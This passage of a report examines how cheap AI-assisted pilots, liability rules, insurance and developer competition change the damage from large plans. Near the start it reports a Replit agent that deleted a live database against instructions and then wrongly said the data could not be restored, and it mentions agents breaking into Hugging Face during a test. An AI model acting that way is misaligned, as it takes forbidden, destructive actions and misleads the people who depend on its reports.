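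A month later, Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a *sandbox*, which restricts the files and internet addresses it can reach, cut its requests for permission by 84 percent in internal use. Safety then depended less on people's decisions and more on these restrictions, so the change is safer only if the agent can't get around them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

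An incident in July 2025 shows why such limits matter. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent could experiment without touching real records.

AI can also simulate the people a plan would affect, which would make some pilots almost free. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that had each been given one person's answers to hundreds of survey questions. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people averaged only about 0.2. A company might still learn something about the average customer from the twins, but it could lose most of the information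 if it used them to replace a trial on real customers.

### What a small trial can miss

Some plans have no useful small version. Ansar and Flyvbjerg give the example of a dam, which is useless if it crosses only nine tenths of a valley. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that it helps if planners underestimate the difficulties of a large project. He reasoned that planners who foresaw the difficulties would never start, and that those who did start would become more creative than they expected once they were in trouble. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think he was right that planners run into trouble but wrong to expect their creativity to rescue the project.

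Other plans work in a pilot and fail when they grow. The economist John List gives several reasons in *The Voltage Effect* (2022). The first result may have been a fluke, the people in the pilot may have been unusual, or the plan may depend on something scarce. A school programme can find 30 excellent teachers, but probably not 30,000.

In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues tested a programme that gave schools an extra teacher on a short-term contract. A charity ran it in some randomly chosen schools and the government ran it in others. Test scores rose where the charity was in charge but not where the government was. Anyone judging from a pilot run by the charity alone would have wrongly expected the programme to work under the government too.

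As tests get cheaper and companies run more of them, more bad ideas will pass by chance. Suppose AI helps a company test 1,000 ideas, of which 10 really work. If the test detects 80 percent of good ideas and wrongly approves 5 percent of bad ones, the company will approve 8 good ideas and about 50 bad ones. A second independent test of the approved ideas would also be cheap, and would leave about 6 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones. But a company that skips the second test could base its large projects on ideas that passed by chance.

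Some effects appear only after people have to decide. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in these women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. No pilot of ordinary length could have revealed this. Pilots also reduce damage only if people act on the results. A 1953 trial had already found that the drug didn't prevent miscarriages, but doctors kept prescribing it.

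Small steps can also lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Each traveller sensibly took a car, bus or plane when that was more convenient, and the railway closed for lack of passengers. Those travellers might have paid to keep it for days of bad weather, but nobody had asked them to choose between having a railway and not having one. Lindblom's method is vulnerable to this, because an official who compares only slight changes to the present policy never evaluates their combined effect.

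### Solar geoengineering

One proposal for cooling the planet combines most of these problems. Aircraft would spread tiny particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did something similar and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius, so we know that this can work. It also looks affordable for many governments. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years.

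Researchers could answer some of the engineering questions with a small trial. A Harvard team planned to release a kilogram or two of particles from a balloon and measure how they spread and reacted with the surrounding air. In 2021 the team cancelled a test flight in Sweden after objections from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and from others. It ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

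No such trial could reveal what a full programme would do to temperatures or rainfall, because the weather naturally varies too much. Suppose the average global temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, with no trend and no link between one year and the next. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a cooling of 0.02 degrees, researchers would need almost 400 years of data before the trial and as many during it. For a cooling of 0.1 degrees they would need about 16 years of each, and for half a degree about one. A trial mild enough to be safe would therefore take centuries to give a result. Getting a result quickly would require so much cooling that the trial would amount to the full programme. Alan Robock and colleagues made this argument in *Science* in 2010. Rainfall in a single region, which farmers would most need to know about, varies even more.

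Governments could instead begin with very few particles and add more each year, watching for harm. This would follow Scott's advice and let them stop if they noticed, for instance, damage to the ozone layer. But stopping becomes more dangerous as the programme grows, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two while the carbon dioxide stays. If the particles had been offsetting a full degree of warming, most of it would return within a decade or so, several times faster than the world is warming now, leaving plants, animals and farmers little time to adapt.

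Stopping after the first year would be easy, because the programme would be masking only a little warming. Each later step would look just as small but would add to the warming that people would suffer if the programme stopped. The programme would become irreversible in practice, even though its particles never stayed up for long. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a sudden stop is less likely than people fear, since governments could keep spare aircraft and would have some months to resume after an interruption. Governments could also phase the programme out over decades. Both measures would require governments to keep cooperating for as long as the warming stays masked.

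### Whether early tests shrink the largest projects

Cheap early tests can stop some large projects from going ahead and make others possible. Ewens and colleagues give the example of a startup with a 20 percent chance of passing its first test, which costs $4 million. If it passes, another $10 million gives it a 40 percent chance of becoming worth $100 million. An investor who had to commit the whole $14 million at the start would refuse, because the overall 8 percent chance of $100 million is worth only $8 million. An investor who can stop if the first test fails comes out $2 million ahead on average.

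If the test costs only $2 million, the lowest chance of passing that an investor should accept falls from about 13 to 7 percent. More startups then get tested, but each one that passes still needs the same $10 million. That fits the finding that surviving startups had raised as much after three years as they would have without cheap computing. The tests changed which companies received large investments, but not the size of those investments.

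SpaceX's small steps also led to a large project. In 2009 it put a 180-kilogram satellite into orbit, and by 2021 it was testing a rocket meant to carry 100 people to Mars. Ansar and Flyvbjerg see this as an advantage of the method, because a project that grows in repeatable steps can become bigger than anyone would dare to build at once.

The effect on damage therefore depends on what people would have done without the test. Suppose each of 100 possible large projects has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that a pilot would reveal, and a separate 2 percent chance of a flaw that appears only at full size. If governments would have built all 100 anyway, about 12 would fail. With pilots, they would cancel 10 and build 90, of which about 2 would fail. But if nobody would have built any of them without a pilot, pilots would raise the number of failures from zero to about 2. The English health service's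 computer programme is an example of the first case, since the government went ahead with it regardless, and many of the startups that investors began to fund after 2006 are examples of the second.

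## Who decides and who pays

Whether a principal runs a pilot depends on how much of the loss it would bear. In the earlier plan, 2,000 is at stake, the error rate is 2 percent and a perfect pilot costs 5. The expected damage without the pilot is 40, so a principal who bears the whole loss runs it. A principal who bears only a tenth of the loss expects to lose 4, so it saves money by skipping the pilot. The expected damage is then still 40, of which 36 falls on other people. Running the pilot saves the principal money only if it bears more than an eighth of the loss.

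The obvious remedy is to make principals pay for the harm they cause. How well that works depends on the liability rule and on how much the principal owns.

### Care and activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. For a driver, the *level of care* includes speed and attention, and the *level of activity* is the number of miles driven. In this report, care affects the error rate, and activity is the number and size of the plans people attempt.

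Under a *negligence* rule, people pay for an accident only if they took less care than the law requires. A driver who always takes that much care never pays, so she has no financial reason to consider the remaining danger to pedestrians when deciding how much to drive. Under *strict liability*, she pays for every accident she causes, so each extra mile adds to what she can expect to pay, even if she drives carefully.

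Suppose a company ranks its possible plans by what each would earn after paying for all reasonable checks. The best would earn 10, the next 9, and so on down through zero into losses. An error in any plan would do 200 of harm to outsiders. The checks cost 5 per plan and cut the chance of an error from 10 to 2 percent, so the expected harm per plan falls from 20 to 4.

Under negligence, the company makes the checks, so it owes nothing and carries out all ten profitable plans, with expected damage of 40. Under strict liability, it makes the same checks but also expects to pay 4 per plan, so it drops the four plans that earn 4 or less. Dropping them gives up 10 in earnings and reduces expected damage by 16, to 24.

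Now suppose AI cuts the cost of running every plan by 3. The company then carries out 13 plans under negligence and 9 under strict liability, so expected damage rises by 12 under either rule. Strict liability therefore doesn't prevent ambition expansion. It only ensures that each added plan earns more than its expected damage, provided that the company can pay for the damage it causes.

Courts could in principle treat doing too much of an activity as careless. Shavell thought they rarely do because they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. Courts may expect more care from someone whose plan could do more harm, but a principal who has taken that care does not have to pay for any harm that still results. The same problem applies to anything else the standard of care leaves out, such as how much a company spends on safety research.

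The rule also affects prices. If taxi drivers owe nothing as long as they drive carefully, fares don't cover the harm to pedestrians, and people take too many taxis. Similarly, if an AI developer owes nothing after taking due care, its customers don't pay for the remaining harm to outsiders and have less reason to limit their use. The problem disappears if the customers would suffer the harm and know how likely it is, because they count it as part of the price.

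Strict liability has a drawback when victims can also reduce the danger. Pedestrians who expect full compensation have less reason to limit how much they walk, even if they cross carefully. Shavell proved that no rule based only on losses and on each side's care can give both sides the right incentives about how much of their activity to engage in. He therefore favoured strict liability where it matters more to limit the activity of those who cause harm. A chemical plant next to a town is one such case, since the residents are just living there.

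### Losses larger than the principal can pay

Strict liability works only if the principal has enough assets to pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who owns 30,000 dollars and could cause 100,000 dollars of harm, and who therefore treats the accident as if it would cost only 30,000. An electricity company with 100 million dollars in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, and also spend too little on making it safe.

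A company that owns 200 and attempts the plan with 2,000 at stake can lose only a tenth of that amount, so it has the same reason to skip the pilot as the principal who bears a tenth of the loss. As plans grow, the company's share of the possible loss shrinks, while the principal's stays at a tenth. The table uses an error rate of 2 percent.

| Stakes | Expected damage | Expected loss to a principal who bears a tenth | Expected loss to a company that owns 200 |
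|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 40 | 4 |

The principal who bears a tenth of the loss starts paying for the pilot once the stakes exceed 2,500. The company with assets of 200 never does, because it can't lose more than it owns. If AI lets small companies attempt much larger plans, more of them will risk causing harm greater than their assets.

A negligence rule can lead such a company to take more care than strict liability would. Suppose the pilot catches only 60 percent of errors. Under strict liability, running it saves the company 60 percent of its expected loss of 4, or 2.4. Under negligence, if a court would treat the pilot as due care, running it removes all liability and saves the full 4. If the pilot takes time and effort worth 3, the company gains by running it under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends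 on care taking time or effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence.

Insurance could cover the rest of the loss, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the person with 30,000 dollars bought 100,000 dollars of cover, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory. The premium would then reflect the whole expected harm, and people would attempt only projects worth that price.

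Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but not how well an electricity company trains its operators. If it charges the same premium either way, the company may take less care than it would without insurance, because then it would risk losing its own assets. An insurer covering AI work could probably check that a company keeps backups, but would find it harder to tell whether the staff really read the code they approve.

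### Weil's proposal for AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a liability system to address both problems. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, argues that negligence law is a weak check on AI developers because a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Under current American law, not building or deploying the system doesn't count as such a precaution. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm.

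American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could treat the development of unpredictable AI the same way. But courts usually require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against this requirement. Developers might meet it, because only a few companies build the most capable models, but people who use AI to carry out their own plans probably wouldn't, because there are millions of them.

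For disasters too large for anyone to repay, Weil proposes *punitive damages*, which courts add to a victim's compensation. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of doing 10 million dollars of harm, which its developer could repay, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a 100 billion dollar disaster. Compensation for the smaller accident costs the developer 100,000 dollars on average, but the expected harm from the disaster is 10 million dollars. To make the developer pay for that expected harm too, a court would have to add 1 billion dollars in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

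The developer might not have a billion dollars either, so Weil would also require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford. That would give a veto to insurers, who don't share the developer's enthusiasm.

Punitive damages could also lead developers to prevent smaller accidents rather than disasters. If the developer in the example cut the chance of the smaller accident to 0.1 percent without making the disaster less likely, its expected punitive damages would fall from 10 million dollars to 1 million. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of his summary. He would award punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of the disaster. He also conceded that the scheme wouldn't work well if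 developers expected few small accidents before a large one.

Other critics would give liability a smaller role. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses what liability could do before and after governments regulate AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says it treats liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Both sides have a point, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt but has to know which precautions to require, whereas a liable developer can look for them itself.

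Weil's plan was still a proposal in February 2026, when he presented it at a talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* identifies ordinary tort law, the judge-made law on compensation for injuries, as still the main American law governing the most advanced AI. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Those fines don't grow with the size of the harm, so they do little to make a developer pay more when the stakes are larger.

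The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove negligence, but they will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If an AI works as intended and carries out a principal's badly chosen plan, victims may have no claim against the AI's maker. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

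### Whether caution rises with the stakes

A principal may become more careful without any new law. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that people don't simply keep using a dangerous technology, as the aviation example also suggested. If household robots sometimes killed cats, their makers would struggle to sell them. He expects people to become more cautious as the possible harm grows. Carlsmith was writing about AI that seeks power against people's wishes, but his argument applies to any failure that would be expensive for whoever deploys the AI.

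His example is Boeing, which lost about 20 billion dollars directly from the 737 MAX crashes and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also fit the argument, since both companies stopped planned work after their models caused trouble.

But when the stakes rise, a principal can take more care and still cause more damage. Suppose its error rate is 2 divided by what it spends on care, so spending 20 gives an error rate of 10 percent. With 200 at stake, spending 20 minimises the sum of spending and expected damage. With 800 at stake, the best amount is 40, which halves the error rate to 5 percent. But the stakes are four times as large, so expected damage doubles from 20 to 40.

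The result depends on how effectively additional spending on care reduces errors. If every extra 10 spent halved the error rate, a principal who bore the whole loss would keep expected damage at about 14, however large the stakes. If each further reduction in errors costs more than that, damage rises with the stakes even though the principal is behaving sensibly. Damage is also higher when the principal bears only a tenth of the loss. With 800 at stake and the error rate still halving for every extra 10 spent, such a principal spends about 13 on care, and expected damage is about 126 instead of 14.

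Carlsmith's argument therefore holds best when the harm can be traced to a principal that can pay for it and that recognises the danger before acting. Boeing was rich, and investigators could identify which aircraft had crashed and why. But the prospect of such losses didn't prevent the faulty design, and most airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second crash, more than four months after the first. The losses gave Boeing a strong reason to fix the aircraft, but only after the people on board had died.

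Carlsmith doubts that caution will be enough for AI. He compares AI to carbon emissions, where each emitter bears only a tiny part of the harm it adds. A developer may reasonably judge that its own system is unlikely to cause a disaster, but the small risks from many developers add up. He also expects useful systems to be hard to resist. If genetically engineered chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic, he writes, people would be under great pressure to use them, even knowing that the chimpanzees might later turn on humans.

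### When developers have rivals

Competition can discourage caution, because a developer that stops to test may lose its lead. Carlsmith describes how a developer that takes more risk can push others to do the same or drop out. If careful developers refuse to cut their testing, the least careful companies may end up with the most capable systems. But he notes that drug companies also compete to be first, and that this hasn't ruined drug safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market keep companies from lowering their safety standards too far.

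Adding a second developer makes a large difference even if neither is racing. In the single-developer model, a developer that values life without AI at 1 and benefits from a safety level of 10 chooses a capability of 9, and the chance of survival is 0.41. Suppose two such developers each gain only from their own system, but a catastrophe caused by either would destroy what both value. The survival formula then uses the sum of their capabilities. This extension and its numbers are original to this report.

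| Choices | Chance of survival | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 9 | 0.17 | 1.65 each |
| Both choose 4 | 0.45 | 2.25 each |
| One chooses 4 and the other 9 | 0.27 | 1.36 and 2.73 |

Each developer does best by choosing 9, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both chose 4. A developer that holds back alone makes survival somewhat more likely but lowers its own payoff. An agreement would help both, but each would gain by breaking it, so they would need a way to check and enforce it.

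Better safety doesn't solve this problem. When the safety level is 2, each developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 37 percent. When the safety level rises to 10, each chooses 9, and the chance drops to 17 percent. If neither developer can choose a capability above 9, further safety work starts to help, but the level has to reach about 171 for a 90 percent chance of survival, compared with about 85 for a single developer.

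In 2023, Oliver Guest and colleagues called this kind of pattern "the dangerous valley problem", a name that *Notes on risk compensation* mentions. As in the U-shaped curve for a single developer, the danger is greatest when AI is safe enough to attract heavy use but not safe enough to justify it. One response is to limit deployment until AI is much safer than it has to be for people to want to use it.

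Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues have modeled how competing developers choose between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of beating its rivals but also makes its system harder to keep safe. When a safety technique improves, a developer can use part of the gain to increase performance. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same, so the improvement may make everyone's systems more powerful but not much safer.

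*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) applied such a model to the price of computing power. When the developers are alike, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if performance grows faster with computing power than safety does. Suppose that danger rises with the ratio of performance to safety, and that doubling the computing power used for each doubles performance but raises safety by only 41 percent. If cheap chips lead developers to double their computing power for both, the ratio rises by 41 percent, and if a tax leads them to halve it, the ratio falls by 29 percent. If safety grew faster than performance, the same tax would increase the danger.

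The paper also found that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, while subsidizing a much more cautious developer usually makes one less likely. It would therefore be risky for a government to support the slightly more careful of two competitors and expect the whole industry to become safer.

### What each remedy changes

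The remedies differ in whether they change the error rate, the number and size of plans, or the loss after an error. The table applies them to the plan with 2,000 at stake, an error rate of 2 percent and a perfect pilot that costs 5. The company owns 200, and the insurance covers the whole loss. For the last row, suppose that 1,500 of the possible loss comes from one irreversible step, and an independent reviewer has a 50 percent chance of noticing an error before the company takes that step.

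| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | All three, but only up to what the company owns | 40 |
| Compulsory insurance, if the insurer can see whether the company ran the pilot | Error rate, number and size | 0 |
| Compulsory insurance, if it can't | Number and size | 40, if the plan goes ahead |
| Limit of 200 on the stakes of each plan | Size | 4 |
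| Required pilot | Error rate | 0 |
| Approval before the irreversible step | Loss after an error | 25 |

An insurer that can't see whether the company ran the pilot charges 40 either way. The company therefore skips the pilot and goes ahead only with plans that earn more than 40. If the insurer can see that the company ran the pilot, it charges only its own costs, so the company spends 5 on testing and saves 40.

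A limit on size reduces damage directly and works even if nobody understands why plans fail. But the company might divide the plan into ten smaller ones with 200 at stake in each, which brings expected damage back to 40. If all ten relied on the same AI, they could also fail together. A limit on the total at stake across all plans would prevent this, though somebody would have to estimate that total in advance. Limits also stop good plans. Shavell objects similarly to minimum asset requirements. If a chemical plant's expected harm is about $100,000, requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some companies that could pay for that harm.

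Requiring a pilot, or several stages with a decision after each, controls how the company tests but gives it no reason to attempt fewer plans. Shavell makes the same point about safety regulation in general, since a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains. If the pilot catches only 60 percent of errors, expected damage is 16 per plan, however many plans the company carries out. If the company also had to buy insurance, it would pay a premium of 16 per plan on top of the 5 for the pilot, so it would drop plans that earn less than 21. The pilot would then control the error rate, and the premium would limit the number and size of plans, even if the insurer couldn't observe anything itself.

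Requiring approval for irreversible steps is useful when people can't predict what will go wrong but can tell which steps they couldn't undo. It need not slow ordinary work much, because only about eight in a thousand of the agent actions that Anthropic examined appeared irreversible. But the reviewer has to be independent of the principal and have time to consider each request, or approval becomes a formality. Someone also has to watch for series of small steps, like those in the geoengineering example, that become irreversible only in combination.

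Rivalry affects all of these remedies. A developer that alone has to run pilots, insure itself or wait for approval may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if the rules bind all developers, each gives up some speed without falling behind the others. In the model with two developers, a limit of 4 on both would raise each one's payoff from 1.65 to 2.25, while a limit on only one would lower that developer's payoff to 1.36. A developer could therefore oppose a rule for itself alone and sincerely support the same rule for its whole industry.
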